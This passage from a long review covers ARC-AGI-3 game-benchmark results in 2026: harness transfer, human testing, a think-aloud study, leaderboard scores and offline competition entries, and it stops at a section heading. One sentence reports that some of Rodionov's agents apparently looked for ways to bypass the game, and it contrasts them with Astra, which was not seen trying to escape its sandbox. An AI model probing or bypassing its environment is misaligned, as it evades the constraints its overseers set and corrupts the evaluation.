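A system that uses 40% of the budget when its copy uses 50% has therefore saved 0.2. The main results were:

| System and what it kept | Saved on rules it had met | Saved on new rules |
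|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, its own notes | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, a program for each rule | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, programs and notes with expert advice | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained weights | 0.57 | 0.29 |

Stored programs helped greatly when a rule reappeared, but only the trained weights measurably helped with new rules. A program that solves one puzzle seldom solves another, even though the generators for the training puzzles all draw on the same 160 basic functions. An agent could in principle have extracted those functions and combined them in new ways, but none of the systems with notes or programs gained measurably from doing so.

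The comparison favours weights in one respect, because Qwen learned by imitating GLM-5.3 Flash, a stronger model that had expert advice. Before training, Qwen solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles with the harness and 31 without it, so some of what it learned was how to use its tools. After training, it solved between 47 and 52 with the harness, more than it had solved either way before, so it must also have become better at the puzzles themselves. Training on 50 rules instead of 25 raised the saving on new rules from 0.29 to 0.40, but training on 100 gave no further improvement.

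Lenton and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with ARC-AGI-3, generating new levels that follow the first-level rules of each public game. The language model Kimi K3.1 Pro played eight levels from each of 15 games and could request demonstrations. It solved 65.8% of the levels whether or not the harness preserved its memory, compared with 25.8% without the harness. The harness therefore helped by changing how the model played, and the stored notes added no measurable benefit.

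The researchers then tested the model on the other ten games. With its memory, it appeared to spend 10% less than the copy without memory, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for testing several systems. When they explicitly asked the model to store useful information, it spent 2% less, which could also be due to chance.

A pilot version that stored a world-model program for each game shows how rules can transfer without learning skill also transferring. It kept programs for three games and used their plans to win its last six levels of sp80 and its last four of ft09 without calling the language model. But it won only one of the 15 games on the first visit.

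Apart from this experiment, researchers have hardly measured whether playing one ARC-AGI-3 game helps an agent learn another. The experiment used one model, at what amounted to low reasoning effort, and only first-level rules. It also didn't test weight training, which had worked on ARC-AGI-1, because Qwen3.5-9B was too slow to play the games. A stronger model might learn more from its notes, or weight training might transfer between games as it did between puzzles, but there is little evidence either way.

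### Harnesses on games their designers had not seen

A harness can transfer knowledge between games because its designer has already done some of the learning. For *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses around the public games ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then ran them on the full public set, which the researchers had not been able to see.

The results varied sharply between games. On a variant of tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with the Duke University harness, which lets the model search its history with Python. On bp35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

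The designers built the harness before they saw tr87, so they couldn't have included the game's rules, and Opus must have learned them while playing. The reasoning ability it needed was already in its weights, and the harness let it store and analyse evidence. The same model and tools weren't enough on bp35, though it's unclear from the score alone whether the agent failed to explore, infer the rules or plan.

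ARC Prize concludes that neither the presentation of the frames nor the format of the interface holds models back, and the result on tr87 supports this. The two scores show that a harness's success on familiar games transfers unevenly to unfamiliar ones. ARC Prize's conclusion that it doesn't transfer is too strong, because the harness worked almost perfectly on tr87, which was unfamiliar to its designers. Uneven transfer is still a good reason not to judge a harness by the games its designers used.

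Rodionov's results point to a difference between the games themselves. He developed his agent mostly on ls20, yet with both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 it scored 100% on tr87 and below 5% on bp35. With GPT-5.5 it scored 57.0% on ls20, about the same as its average over all the public games, so working mainly on ls20 had evidently not given him a harness that suited that game best. Tycho later completed every public game, including bp35, with GPT-5.6 Sol.

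*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* measured harness transfer on a larger scale, with language models in place of human designers. Each model built a harness, ran it on five public games, and revised it twice using the results. The researchers tested every version on 20 other games that had no influence on the revisions. They did 27 runs, three for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort.

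| Games | Average RHAE before revision | Average gain after two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Five used for revision | 26.1% | 8.4 points |
| Twenty held out | 24.5% | 2.8 points |

The first versions did about equally well on both groups of games, but the revisions helped mainly on the games the models had used to make them. The 95% confidence interval for the gain on the other, held-out games runs from −1.4 to 7.4 points, so the average benefit could be zero. Individual runs differed greatly. In repeated tests, one model's revisions raised the held-out score by about 31 points, and another's lowered it by about 17.

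The models never chose to keep an earlier version, even when a revision had made the harness worse, and this was part of the problem. When the researchers picked whichever of the three versions scored highest on the five development games, the average gain on the held-out games rose to 4.5 points (confidence interval 0.8 to 8.7).

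## How people learn unfamiliar games

ARC Prize describes its games as 100% solvable by people who have never seen them. It bases this claim on tests of members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, though ARC Prize's later data release lists 458 participants.

### ARC Prize's human tests

Each session lasted 90 minutes and paid $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game solved. Participants received no instructions for the games and had one attempt at each, but they could restart the current level. ARC Prize prompted them to stop after 20 minutes on a game and ended the attempt after 30.

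The median attempt took 7.4 minutes, with a median of 8.1 for successful attempts and 5.9 for unsuccessful ones. Many who failed therefore gave up long before the time limit. The bonus may have encouraged some of them to move on to an easier game. ARC Prize excluded sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort.

About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. "Humans solve 100%" therefore means that at least two people finished each game. It doesn't mean that a typical person can finish all of them, or even most. On the 25 public games, ARC Prize's figures add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, a success rate of 42%. The rate varies widely between games:

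| Game | People who tried it | People who finished it |
|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 |
| cd82 | 11 | 8 |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 |
| ka59 | 10 | 3 |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 |

A game can pass this test even if most people fail it. Suppose each person has a 20% chance of finishing a game. If ten people try it, the chance that at least two succeed is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} - 10 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^{9} \approx 0.62$$

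People sometimes get stuck where models do. Of the ten people who played ka59, two completed the first level but not the second, as Opus 4.7 did, and three didn't complete any level.

The human baseline used for scoring excludes people who failed a level, so the baseline for the last level of bp35 comes from only two players.

### How quickly people learn

Researchers measured how fast people learn video games long before ARC-AGI-3. For *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues gave people at least 15 minutes with one of four Atari games they hadn't played before, and told them only which keys they could use. In three of the games, players reached the score of a DeepMind game tester who had practised for two hours. This comparison favours the new players because it uses their best scores so far and the tester's average.

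The researchers also compared people with Double DQN (DDQN), a deep reinforcement learning system that learns each game from scratch. Within minutes, people passed the scores that DDQN had reached after 115 hours of play. In Frostbite and Venture, they also beat the scores it had reached after 920 hours, although DDQN eventually did better than people in the other two games.

People were similarly quick on a much larger set of games. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, the paper that introduced EMPA, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) tested 300 people on 90 games simpler than Atari's. People typically learned a game in a few minutes, or several hundred actions. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient on 67 of the 90 games.

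People vary widely in how well they learn new games, which averages don't show. In *Language and Experience* (2025), the median participant solved nine of ten new games, but one game required players to test combinations of objects systematically. A quarter of the participants did this efficiently, while 40% couldn't solve even two of its four levels.

### What people already know

People learn quickly partly because they already know a lot about objects and how they behave. In Frostbite, the player jumps between ice floes, catches fish and avoids birds. Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues tested which kinds of knowledge raised people's scores in their first attempt:

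| Condition | Average first score |
|---|---|
| Normal game | 356 |
| Animals blurred beyond recognition | 417 |
| After watching a good player for 86 seconds | 1,144 |
| After reading the manual | 1,848 |

Recognising a bird made no measurable difference, probably because birds in the game don't behave like real ones (they push the player around, for example). Learning what the birds do in the game helped a great deal. Players of the blurred version still had some visual clues, though, because the water, ice and igloos remained recognisable.

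*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) removed such clues from a game one kind at a time. The player climbs between platforms to collect a key and reach a door, while avoiding spikes and an enemy. All versions had the same layout and shortest solution, and 120 people who didn't know the goal played each version.

| Change to the game | Average time (minutes) | Deaths | Game states visited |
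|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects look like plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects look misleading, such as an enemy drawn as a coin | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Empty space is disguised, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
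| Plain blocks cover the platforms and hide the real objects among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All knowledge about objects is useless | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

Changes to physics and controls slowed players less. Turning the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the average time to about three minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys.

Familiar pictures helped people guess the goal. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and the door looked like plain blocks, only 42 of 120 players reached the key first.

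The disguises might also have slowed people down by making the screen more confusing. To check this, Dubey and colleagues trained a curiosity-driven reinforcement learning agent on similar versions of a smaller game. Most of the disguises made no significant difference to the agent, which had no prior knowledge of keys or ladders. The exception was the version in which things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, where the agent needed nearly twice as many actions. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the design of the agent's neural network, which treats similar images similarly.

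ARC-AGI-3 excludes recognisable pictures but keeps visible, persistent objects. In Dubey and colleagues' game, removing recognisable pictures raised the average completion time from 1.8 to 4.3 minutes, and hiding which blocks were objects raised it to 7.7. If the same is true of ARC-AGI-3, its players cannot use some helpful knowledge but can still use the assumptions that help them most.

Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game by Dubey and colleagues, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward because it found hidden prizes.

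### A think-aloud study of ARC-AGI-3

In a study published in October 2026, Liu and colleagues had people talk continuously while they played the public ARC-AGI-3 games, because a record of moves doesn't show what a player believes. Someone who keeps pushing a block may be testing a rule, following a plan or persisting in a mistake.

Players recruited online followed a tutorial on the controls, then had ten minutes to finish a practice game. Each player then received three ARC-AGI-3 games, with up to an hour per game. Players were asked to prioritize detailed commentary over speed, and a reminder appeared after about ten seconds of silence. The study covers 144 successful playthroughs by 64 people, totaling 136,876 actions.

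For comparison, Liu and colleagues collected 250 published playthroughs by language models, one per game for each of ten setups. Of these, 100 came from models on their own and 150 from models with VISTA, Schema, OPINE-World or the Provider Adapter. Most comparisons use the 119 successful playthroughs with VISTA, Schema and OPINE-World.

The researchers then worked out what each player understood and when:

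1. Two of them studied the games' code and listed 354 mechanisms, including the 320 that a player needs in order to finish.
2. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote detectors for the game code, which recorded when each mechanism first took effect.
3. The model read each player's words alongside the moves and marked when the player first showed a correct understanding of each mechanism. A correct explanation counted, as did a purposeful action whose result ruled out other explanations. Winning or triggering the mechanism by accident did not.
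4. It also classified the purpose of each stretch of play. The researchers linked mistakes to any later corrections.

People checked samples of the labels and found no errors in 30 labels for when a mechanism took effect, none in 30 for the purpose of an action, and three in 100 for when a player understood a mechanism. Finding no errors in 30 labels is compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%. Liu and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the labels on analogies, rough descriptions or mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled some of its own playthroughs, so the labels may be more reliable for its own writing than for people's speech.

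### People and models compared

| Measure | People | Models with harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Playthroughs with an analogy to something outside the game | 25.7% | 21.8% |
| Playthroughs with a qualitative description of a mechanism | 50.0% | 14.3% |
| Actions that only pursue a goal | 47.2% | 57.1% |
| Actions that only gather information | 9.1% | 11.9% |
| Actions that do both | 28.4% | 30.5% |
| False conclusions about mechanisms that the player later corrected | 11 of 15 | 451 of 593 |
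| Failed attempts at a goal from which the player recovered | 916 of 1,002 | 728 of 822 |
| Slips, such as a misplaced click, that the player corrected | 134 of 136 | 6 of 7 |

People and models both sometimes understood a rule before seeing it in action. In the game tu93, one person identified the green endpoint as the goal before action 14 and reached it at action 23. People anticipated 4.0% of mechanisms (57 of 1,425), while the models with VISTA, Schema and OPINE-World anticipated between 7.3% and 11.3%. The models may have been better at guessing, or they may have seen these public games in training. Liu and colleagues note that anticipation alone doesn't prove memorisation.

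Analogies were about equally common, and the difference of four percentage points could be due to chance with so few playthroughs. One person thought an object in bp35 was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, then dropped the idea when it didn't work. One model compared lf52 to peg solitaire, and another compared ft09 to the puzzle Lights Out.

The largest difference was in qualitative descriptions, which explain how something works without giving all its conditions, timing or amounts. One person said that an enemy in tu93 followed the player's path and planned to lead it on a detour, but didn't work out how far behind it would be. OPINE-World, by contrast, recorded the exact rows that a patrolling enemy visited and found that it returned after eight moves. Part of the difference may come from how the two groups expressed their ideas, because people were speaking aloud while the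 models were writing notes and code that they needed for planning.

Among actions with a labelled purpose, about 44% of people's and 43% of models' were at least partly meant to gather information. People more often explored without a hypothesis, as when a player in lf52 clicked on unfamiliar purple objects just to see what would happen. Such exploration made up 40.6% of people's information-gathering actions and 10.7% of models'. Hypothesis testing made up 49% of these actions in both groups.

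The difference in open exploration may be smaller than it looks, because 35.5% of the models' information-gathering actions were labeled as mixed, compared with 0.1% of people's. If most of those mixed actions included open exploration, the difference would disappear. Still, models usually had a specific idea of the goal even when they were unsure of it, naming at least one candidate on 79 of 83 such occasions, compared with 36 of 57 for people.

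People corrected 73% of their false conclusions and models corrected 76%, but the human figure comes from only 15 mistakes. Models made many more recorded mistakes, but this doesn't show that they understood the games less well. They state their beliefs in notes and code, which makes errors easier to find, while a person may hold a false belief without mentioning it. In both groups, failed attempts are easier to see than false beliefs. People and models each had about seven failed attempts per playthrough and recovered from about nine in ten.

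These recovery rates probably overstate how well either group recovers in general, because a player who never recovered from a serious mistake would usually not have finished the game. The study's human players may also be better or more persistent than ARC Prize's testers, who finished only 42% of their attempts at the same games.

Models showed that they understood a rule an average of 24.4 actions after it first took effect, compared with 90.8 for people. However, people had been told to prioritise commentary over speed, and they may have understood a rule well before they mentioned it.

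GPT-6 Astra's records show that a player's words may reveal little about how well it plays. With the Provider Adapter, Astra finished all 25 games, but its records contained evidence of understanding for only 41.2% of the mechanisms. With the Standard harness, it finished just 12 games, but its records contained such evidence for 77.5% of the mechanisms it had encountered.

### Playing again after a win

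People tend to find shorter solutions once they know the rules. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar et al., 2026) compared 32 people with eight reasoning models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families on simple video games with hidden rules. Most of the models needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time. For later wins on the same level, people needed a median of 32 steps and the models between 45 and 88.

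The models often replayed their first winning route exactly, even when they had already described a shorter one in their reasoning. This was less common in the larger Qwen models and almost absent in the DeepSeek models, so it isn't a general limit of language models. People solved 75% of the levels, compared with 65% for the best model, but people had 60 seconds per level, while the models had no such time limit and read an exact list of objects and positions.

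*Learn2Play Bench*, which lets players repeat text games with hidden rules, found a similar difference among stronger models. In games that stayed the same between attempts, the average similarity between successive attempts was 0.54 for the top three people and 0.66 for agents. After a disappointing attempt, these people set a new personal best on the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents.

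The best of 21 to 30 students in each game reached a peak score of 84.3, averaged across games. The best agent, Opus 5 in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, scored 81.8, but this is an average over three trials rather than a best result. The top five students averaged 75.1. People did better in games that rewarded new strategies, while agents did better in games that required long sequences of actions or precise calculation.

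### Human abilities that agents match

The best agents now learn ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than people do. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. According to R&D World, this figure comes from a run with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, in which Astra needed 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. The human baseline leaves out people who failed a level, so Astra's lead over the typical tester is larger than these figures show.

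Agents with good harnesses also match successful players at testing hypotheses and recovering from failed plans. The evidence is weaker for exploring without a hypothesis and for finding new strategies after a success, and people may still be better at both.

People reach these results using assumptions about objects that they have held since infancy, and they often act on a rough idea of a rule and refine it as they play. Agents instead draw on knowledge from training and tend to write rules down exactly, as Astra did in its symbolic shorthand and Tycho did in programs. Planning with exact rules saves actions but requires a lot of computation. The run in which Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $345 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $14 per game, plus $5 if they won.

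## Which architectures fell short and what raised scores in 2026

Researchers have tried five families of system on games with unstated rules, and each family supplies some of the six abilities and lacks others.

| Family | What it supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Search and frame-change predictors | Exploration, memory of visited states | Hypothesis testing, goal inference, rules that transfer to the next level |
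| Reinforcement learning from scratch | Exploration and, in systems such as Dreamer, a world model | Speed, and any way to infer a goal before the first reward |
| Language models choosing one action at a time | Knowledge from training, hypotheses in words | In early 2026, informative tests, a coherent world model and memory of earlier reasoning |
| Language models that write code | A world model they can run, tests against a log, memory in files | A reliable way to infer the goal |
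| Frontier models with retained reasoning | Exploration, testing, modelling, goal inference and memory within one game | Evidence of transfer between games |

Search programs never represent rules, only a map of the states they have visited. The map can predict the result of repeating an action in one of those states, but it can't predict what will happen in a new level. StochasticGoose's network could generalise to similar frames, but it predicted only whether a frame would change.

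Search also outperformed language models by less than the 2025 preview's ranking suggests. *The Game I Cannot Play* (2026), a blog post from March, notes that none of the top three entries used a language model, and attributes this to training that taught the models to process information and not to explore. But the organisers ranked entries by completed levels, and by score, which takes actions into account, the language-model entry Fluxonian came second.

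Reinforcement learning from scratch could in principle learn most of these games, but not within a budget of a few hundred actions.

Choosing one action at a time limits models less than the low scores of early 2026 suggested. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, where a model still chooses a single action in each reply. The architecture families are largely different ways of using a model, so the same model can appear in more than one. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private games when it chose single actions, and 84.3% on the easier public games when it wrote the rules as a program in OPINE-World.

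Few families have scores on all three sets of games:

| Family | Public set | Semi-private set | 2026 competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action at a time | Opus 4.8: 4.8% | Opus 4.8: 1.5%; GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% | — |
| Code-writing models | GPT-5.5 in OPINE-World: 84.3% | — | "No Silver Bullets" agent: 75.56% |
| Retained reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol: 38.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 99.9% | — |

This table excludes search programs because their best-known scores come from the preview, which used different games and an earlier scoring formula. Competition entries run without internet access, so they can't use commercial models through the providers' APIs.

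### Verified scores from March to November

Claude Opus 4.6 led at the March launch with 0.50%, according to R&D World, while the Google, OpenAI and xAI models scored close to zero. The table shows the leading models' scores on the semi-private games from then on.

| Tested in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | — |
| Before July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | — |
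| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | — |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | — |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The Standard harness figures for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results that ARC Prize released on December 4. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had earlier given 79% for Fable 5.2. ARC Prize's list of results doesn't show which figure is correct, because its only score for Fable 5.2, 97.72%, must come from the Provider Adapter. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra on the Standard harness with either figure, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter.

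TNW warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many did in September, because the scores come from different harnesses. Astra's like-for-like score is 62.7%, still eight times Sol's.

Progress has been uneven across the industry. ARC Prize lists xAI's Grok 4.7 at 10.05% in September, and Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82% and Meta's Muse Spark Open at 0.42% in October. The description from March is still roughly accurate for models like these.

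Success on static puzzles doesn't guarantee success in the games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and 72.44%. The list omits the harness used for each score, so some of that gap may come from the test conditions.

Higher scores didn't always cost more. Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% on the 55 games at a cost of over $10,000, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize responded by planning a hard spending limit per game. Astra's 99.9% run with the adapter cost about $342 per game, less than its best run with the Standard harness. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra could play all 25 public games in Tycho's direct-reasoning setup for $49, about $2 per game. The games and harness differ, so the two per-game prices don't give an exact rate of decline.

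ARC Prize also estimates that the electricity a human tester's brain uses costs less than a tenth of a cent per attempted game. The roughly $14 per game that it paid its testers is a more useful comparison, because a person needs more than electricity.

### How GPT-6 Astra played

Astra's score does not reflect most of its lead over the median tested human, because each level's score is capped at 115%. Astra used 51.7% fewer actions on average, but it would have earned the same credit for using 7% fewer.

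The extra 15% can also make up for a slow level elsewhere in the game. Suppose an agent earns the maximum on the first five levels of a six-level game. The weights of those levels add up to 15, and the weight of the last level is 6, so the agent scores 100% if

$$\frac{15 \times 1.15 + 6\,S_6}{21} \ge 1$$

This requires $S_6 \ge 0.625$, which allows the agent about 26% more actions than the human baseline on the last level. An agent can therefore get a perfect score even if it uses more actions than the median player on some levels.

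ARC Prize was most struck by Astra's notes. Astra wrote a game's mechanisms as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. In bp35, where gravity can point upwards and clicking a green support removes it, notes of this kind might look like this (the notation here is invented):

```text
click(G)        -> remove G
grav=up & free(above) -> y-1, repeat
now: P(12,7) grav=up G at (12,6),(30,9)
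plan: L x3, click(12,6)
```

The first two lines are rules that hold throughout the game, the third is the current state, and the fourth is a plan. Separating them makes it easy to update the state after each move without rewriting the rules. Short notes are especially useful with the Standard harness, where Astra's records also showed more of what it understood.

Symbolic notes alone can't explain Astra's success, because Claude Opus 5 had already used something similar and scored 30.2%. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 translated tasks into algebraic notation, which ARC Prize's testers hadn't seen a model do before. Compact notation helps a model work with its theory of the game, but the theory must also be correct.

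ARC Prize did not observe Astra trying to break out of the sandbox, but some of Rodionov's agents had apparently looked for ways to bypass the game.

### Open-weight systems on limited hardware

The ARC Prize competition measures what a system can do offline. Entrants use open-weight models, which anyone can download, and Kaggle, which hosts the contest, runs each entry on limited hardware. This rules out the largest models and limits computing time.

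The Duck, from Tufa Labs, won the first interim prize, for entries up to June 30. ARC Prize describes it as a spiritual successor to the same lab's StochasticGoose, although it uses a language model, Qwen 3.6 27B, with 27 billion parameters. The system runs in a loop:

1. The harness turns the game state into variables in a live Python session.
2. The model looks at the board as a picture, as a text grid or through a tool that enlarges regions, whichever suits the moment.
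3. It reasons, runs code, takes an action and sees the result.
4. When the conversation gets too long, the harness deletes the oldest messages and keeps the instructions and recent history.

Deleting old messages is the same crude method that OpenAI criticised in the official harness. A live Python session reduces the loss because its variables survive after the messages that created them are deleted. The model still has to store important information before the harness deletes it.

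Tufa Labs attributes its gains to better base models and to giving the model images as well as text. The model played worse with the team's hand-designed tools than when it improvised.

The runners-up, Reki and forge, both used the vision-language model Gemma-4-31B to choose actions directly, without writing code. Reki shows the model recent frames and prompts it for a description of what changed, a short plan and the next one to four actions. About every ten steps, it also updates a written reflection. Reki's exploration is partly borrowed from the search programs. For exploratory clicks, fixed rules favour small, rare-coloured shapes that look like buttons, and another rule stops clicks on types of object that never respond.

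The third-place entry, forge, can generate several candidate actions, score them and force reversible moves when the model is uncertain, but its best run had all of these features switched off. Together with The Duck's experience, this suggests that extra control logic can hinder a small model. The evidence is weak, however, because forge's creator warned that results on the public games were a poor guide to leaderboard results.

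Frieder's "No Silver Bullets" agent takes a much larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and compresses it to fit on one graphics card. The model has 176 billion parameters, which would take up 352 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. At three bits each they would take up 66 gigabytes, and the card, an RTX PRO 6000, has 96. The compression has three parts:

- Expert pruning removes some of the model's experts, subnetworks of which only a few process any one token.
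- Quantization stores each number in the remaining experts with three bits.
- Distillation trains the compressed model to imitate the original, which recovers some of the lost accuracy.

Speed mattered as well as size because the run had to finish in nine hours. An agent that played 55 games one after another would have less than ten minutes for each, so the system plays several at once. A small drafting model proposes upcoming tokens and the large model checks them, which is faster than generating every token separately. The server also moves part of each agent's history to ordinary memory and keeps its session between tool calls, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the same text.

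The agent doesn't train on the test games and has no learned exploration policy. But Frieder's team used reinforcement learning beforehand on recorded play from the same setup, and one of its selected entries switches to the resulting weights after six hours.

Frieder's agent scored 75.56% on the leaderboard that Kaggle shows while a contest is running. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the final ranking with 72.56%, ahead of Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model. Kaggle decides final rankings on separate data, so the higher score doesn't show that Frieder's agent is the better system.

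Across the ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 contests, 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries. The winning solutions are open source and can run offline. Nobody earned the $700,000 Grand Prize, which requires a score of 100% according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*. Fox and colleagues won the separate paper contest with their searchable log.

### Comparisons that change one thing at a time

Between March and November, the models, their memory and the software around them all changed. Several comparisons keep most of these fixed:

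| What changed | What stayed the same | Games | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | Official harness | Semi-private | 1.5% | 30.2% |
| Model, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness, maximum effort | Semi-private | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| Memory, from Standard to Provider Adapter | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Semi-private | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Memory, from Standard to Provider Adapter | Gemini 4 Argon | Semi-private | 49.8% | 97.5% |
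| Harness, from official to VISTA | Claude Opus 5 | Public | 40.7% | 100% |

The better model contributed more than the change in memory to the rise from Sol's 7.8% in July to Astra's 98.6% in September. Switching from Sol to Astra first adds 55 points, and retaining reasoning then adds 36. The split may differ if the memory changes first, but nobody has published Sol's semi-private score with retained reasoning. Sol scored 38.3% with retained reasoning on the public games, which are easier, so the memory change would probably have added no more than about 30 points to its semi-private score, leaving at least 60 for the better model.

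Retaining a theory helps more when the theory is correct, so the same change in memory can help a stronger model more. But a model that already takes very good notes has less to gain. Fable 5.2 gained about 16 points from the adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra gained 30 and Argon gained 48, and all three then scored above 97%. They seem similarly able to learn the games, and their scores on the Standard harness differ mainly because of how well each works without its earlier reasoning.

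Around the time it tested Opus 4.8, ARC Prize rewrote the official test's prompt to explicitly invite models to carry information forward. This change came too early to explain the largest gains, since the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% came later.

The jump to 30.2% in July is harder to interpret. ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, which let it explore and plan with less help. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features Claude's already had. If it did, part of the gap between Sol and Opus 5 reflects memory. The dispute doesn't affect the comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, since both are Claude models.

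### Claude Opus 5 with and without a custom harness

Several teams gave Opus 5 a better harness and reached nearly the same score. NVIDIA (2026) reported 100% on the public set with its agent AVO (Agentic Variation Operators), and Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports almost the same score with a general toolkit for building agents. VISTA and Tycho also reached 100% with Opus 5.

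NVIDIA and Strands Agents both present this as a rise from about 30%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that baseline as 30.16%, measured at a single level of reasoning effort on the semi-private games, while the new scores come from the public games. VISTA's researchers measured 40.68% for Opus 5 on the public games with the official harness. The custom harnesses therefore added about 59 points, and the other ten or so points of the reported rise come from comparing different games.

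NVIDIA first used AVO to speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. For ARC-AGI-3, the company kept the agent and replaced the task-specific tools and scoring. The agent has a persistent memory, and a supervisor watches its progress and can intervene when it stalls. AVO needed about 12% fewer actions than VISTA with the same model, but the systems differ in too many ways to attribute the reduction to the supervisor or any other single part.

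The Strands harness is simpler. It closely follows Fox and colleagues' design and keeps a complete log that the model can search. Opus 5 saves its next actions to a file, and the harness carries them out before calling the model again.

Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games, or about 29 per game. The published code creates a fresh agent at every call, so all information about earlier play has to come from the model's files. Opus 5 therefore reached 99.95% without the continuous private reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves. A complete record and the tools to search it were enough to reach that score, at least for a model this strong on the public games. GPT-5.5 scored only 41.2% with a similar log, though it was limited to 500 actions per game.

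It remains unclear whether a custom harness would help Opus 5 as much on hidden games, because all four near-perfect results use the public set. Results with the Provider Adapter show that better memory also helps on hidden games, but the adapter doesn't provide code execution, so they don't measure the effect of the scripts and search tools that the custom harnesses add.

### Training on similar games

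Knowing a game in advance can raise an agent's score without making it better at learning. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an open-source project in which agents write manuals for games they have played, which other agents can read. GPT-5.6 scored 100% on the public set, but it had notes from its own earlier runs, according to Agno, the company behind the project. Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42% after reading GPT-5.6's manuals, whereas its successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, has an official score of only 35%.

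ARC Prize designed the public and semi-private sets to share few mechanisms, so knowledge of the public games can't by itself explain a score of 99.9% on the semi-private set. A high public score also doesn't require special training. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on its own, which gives no sign that it had been trained on such games, but it reached 84.3% in OPINE-World with the same weights.

A laboratory could also give a model broader practice by generating thousands of games with hidden rules and training it to investigate them, much as meta-reinforcement learning does. The model would gain a real skill that it could use on hidden games, but the skill might not extend far beyond grid puzzles. ARC Prize's reading of Opus 5's reasoning can't rule out such training, because a model that had practised would also explore and plan well.

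In ARC Prize's list, the best score on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 rose only from 92.5% for the GPT-5.6 models to 95.0% for the GPT-6 models, while the ARC-AGI-3 score with the Standard harness rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. The contrast is partly a ceiling effect, because ARC-AGI-2 had little room left for improvement, but it fits an improvement in acting over many steps better than one in reasoning about a single puzzle. Training on games, software engineering, computer use or any other long task with feedback could have caused that improvement. No published experiment varies this training while holding the rest of a frontier model fixed.

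## What ARC-AGI-3 scores can and cannot show

ARC Prize built ARC-AGI-3 to measure how far current AI is from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. A score is good evidence about that ability only if four premises hold:

- The games are new to the system.
- A system can't win them efficiently without exploring, modelling, inferring goals and planning.
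- The harness adds no knowledge of its own.
- The human baseline is a fair standard.

### Whether the games are new

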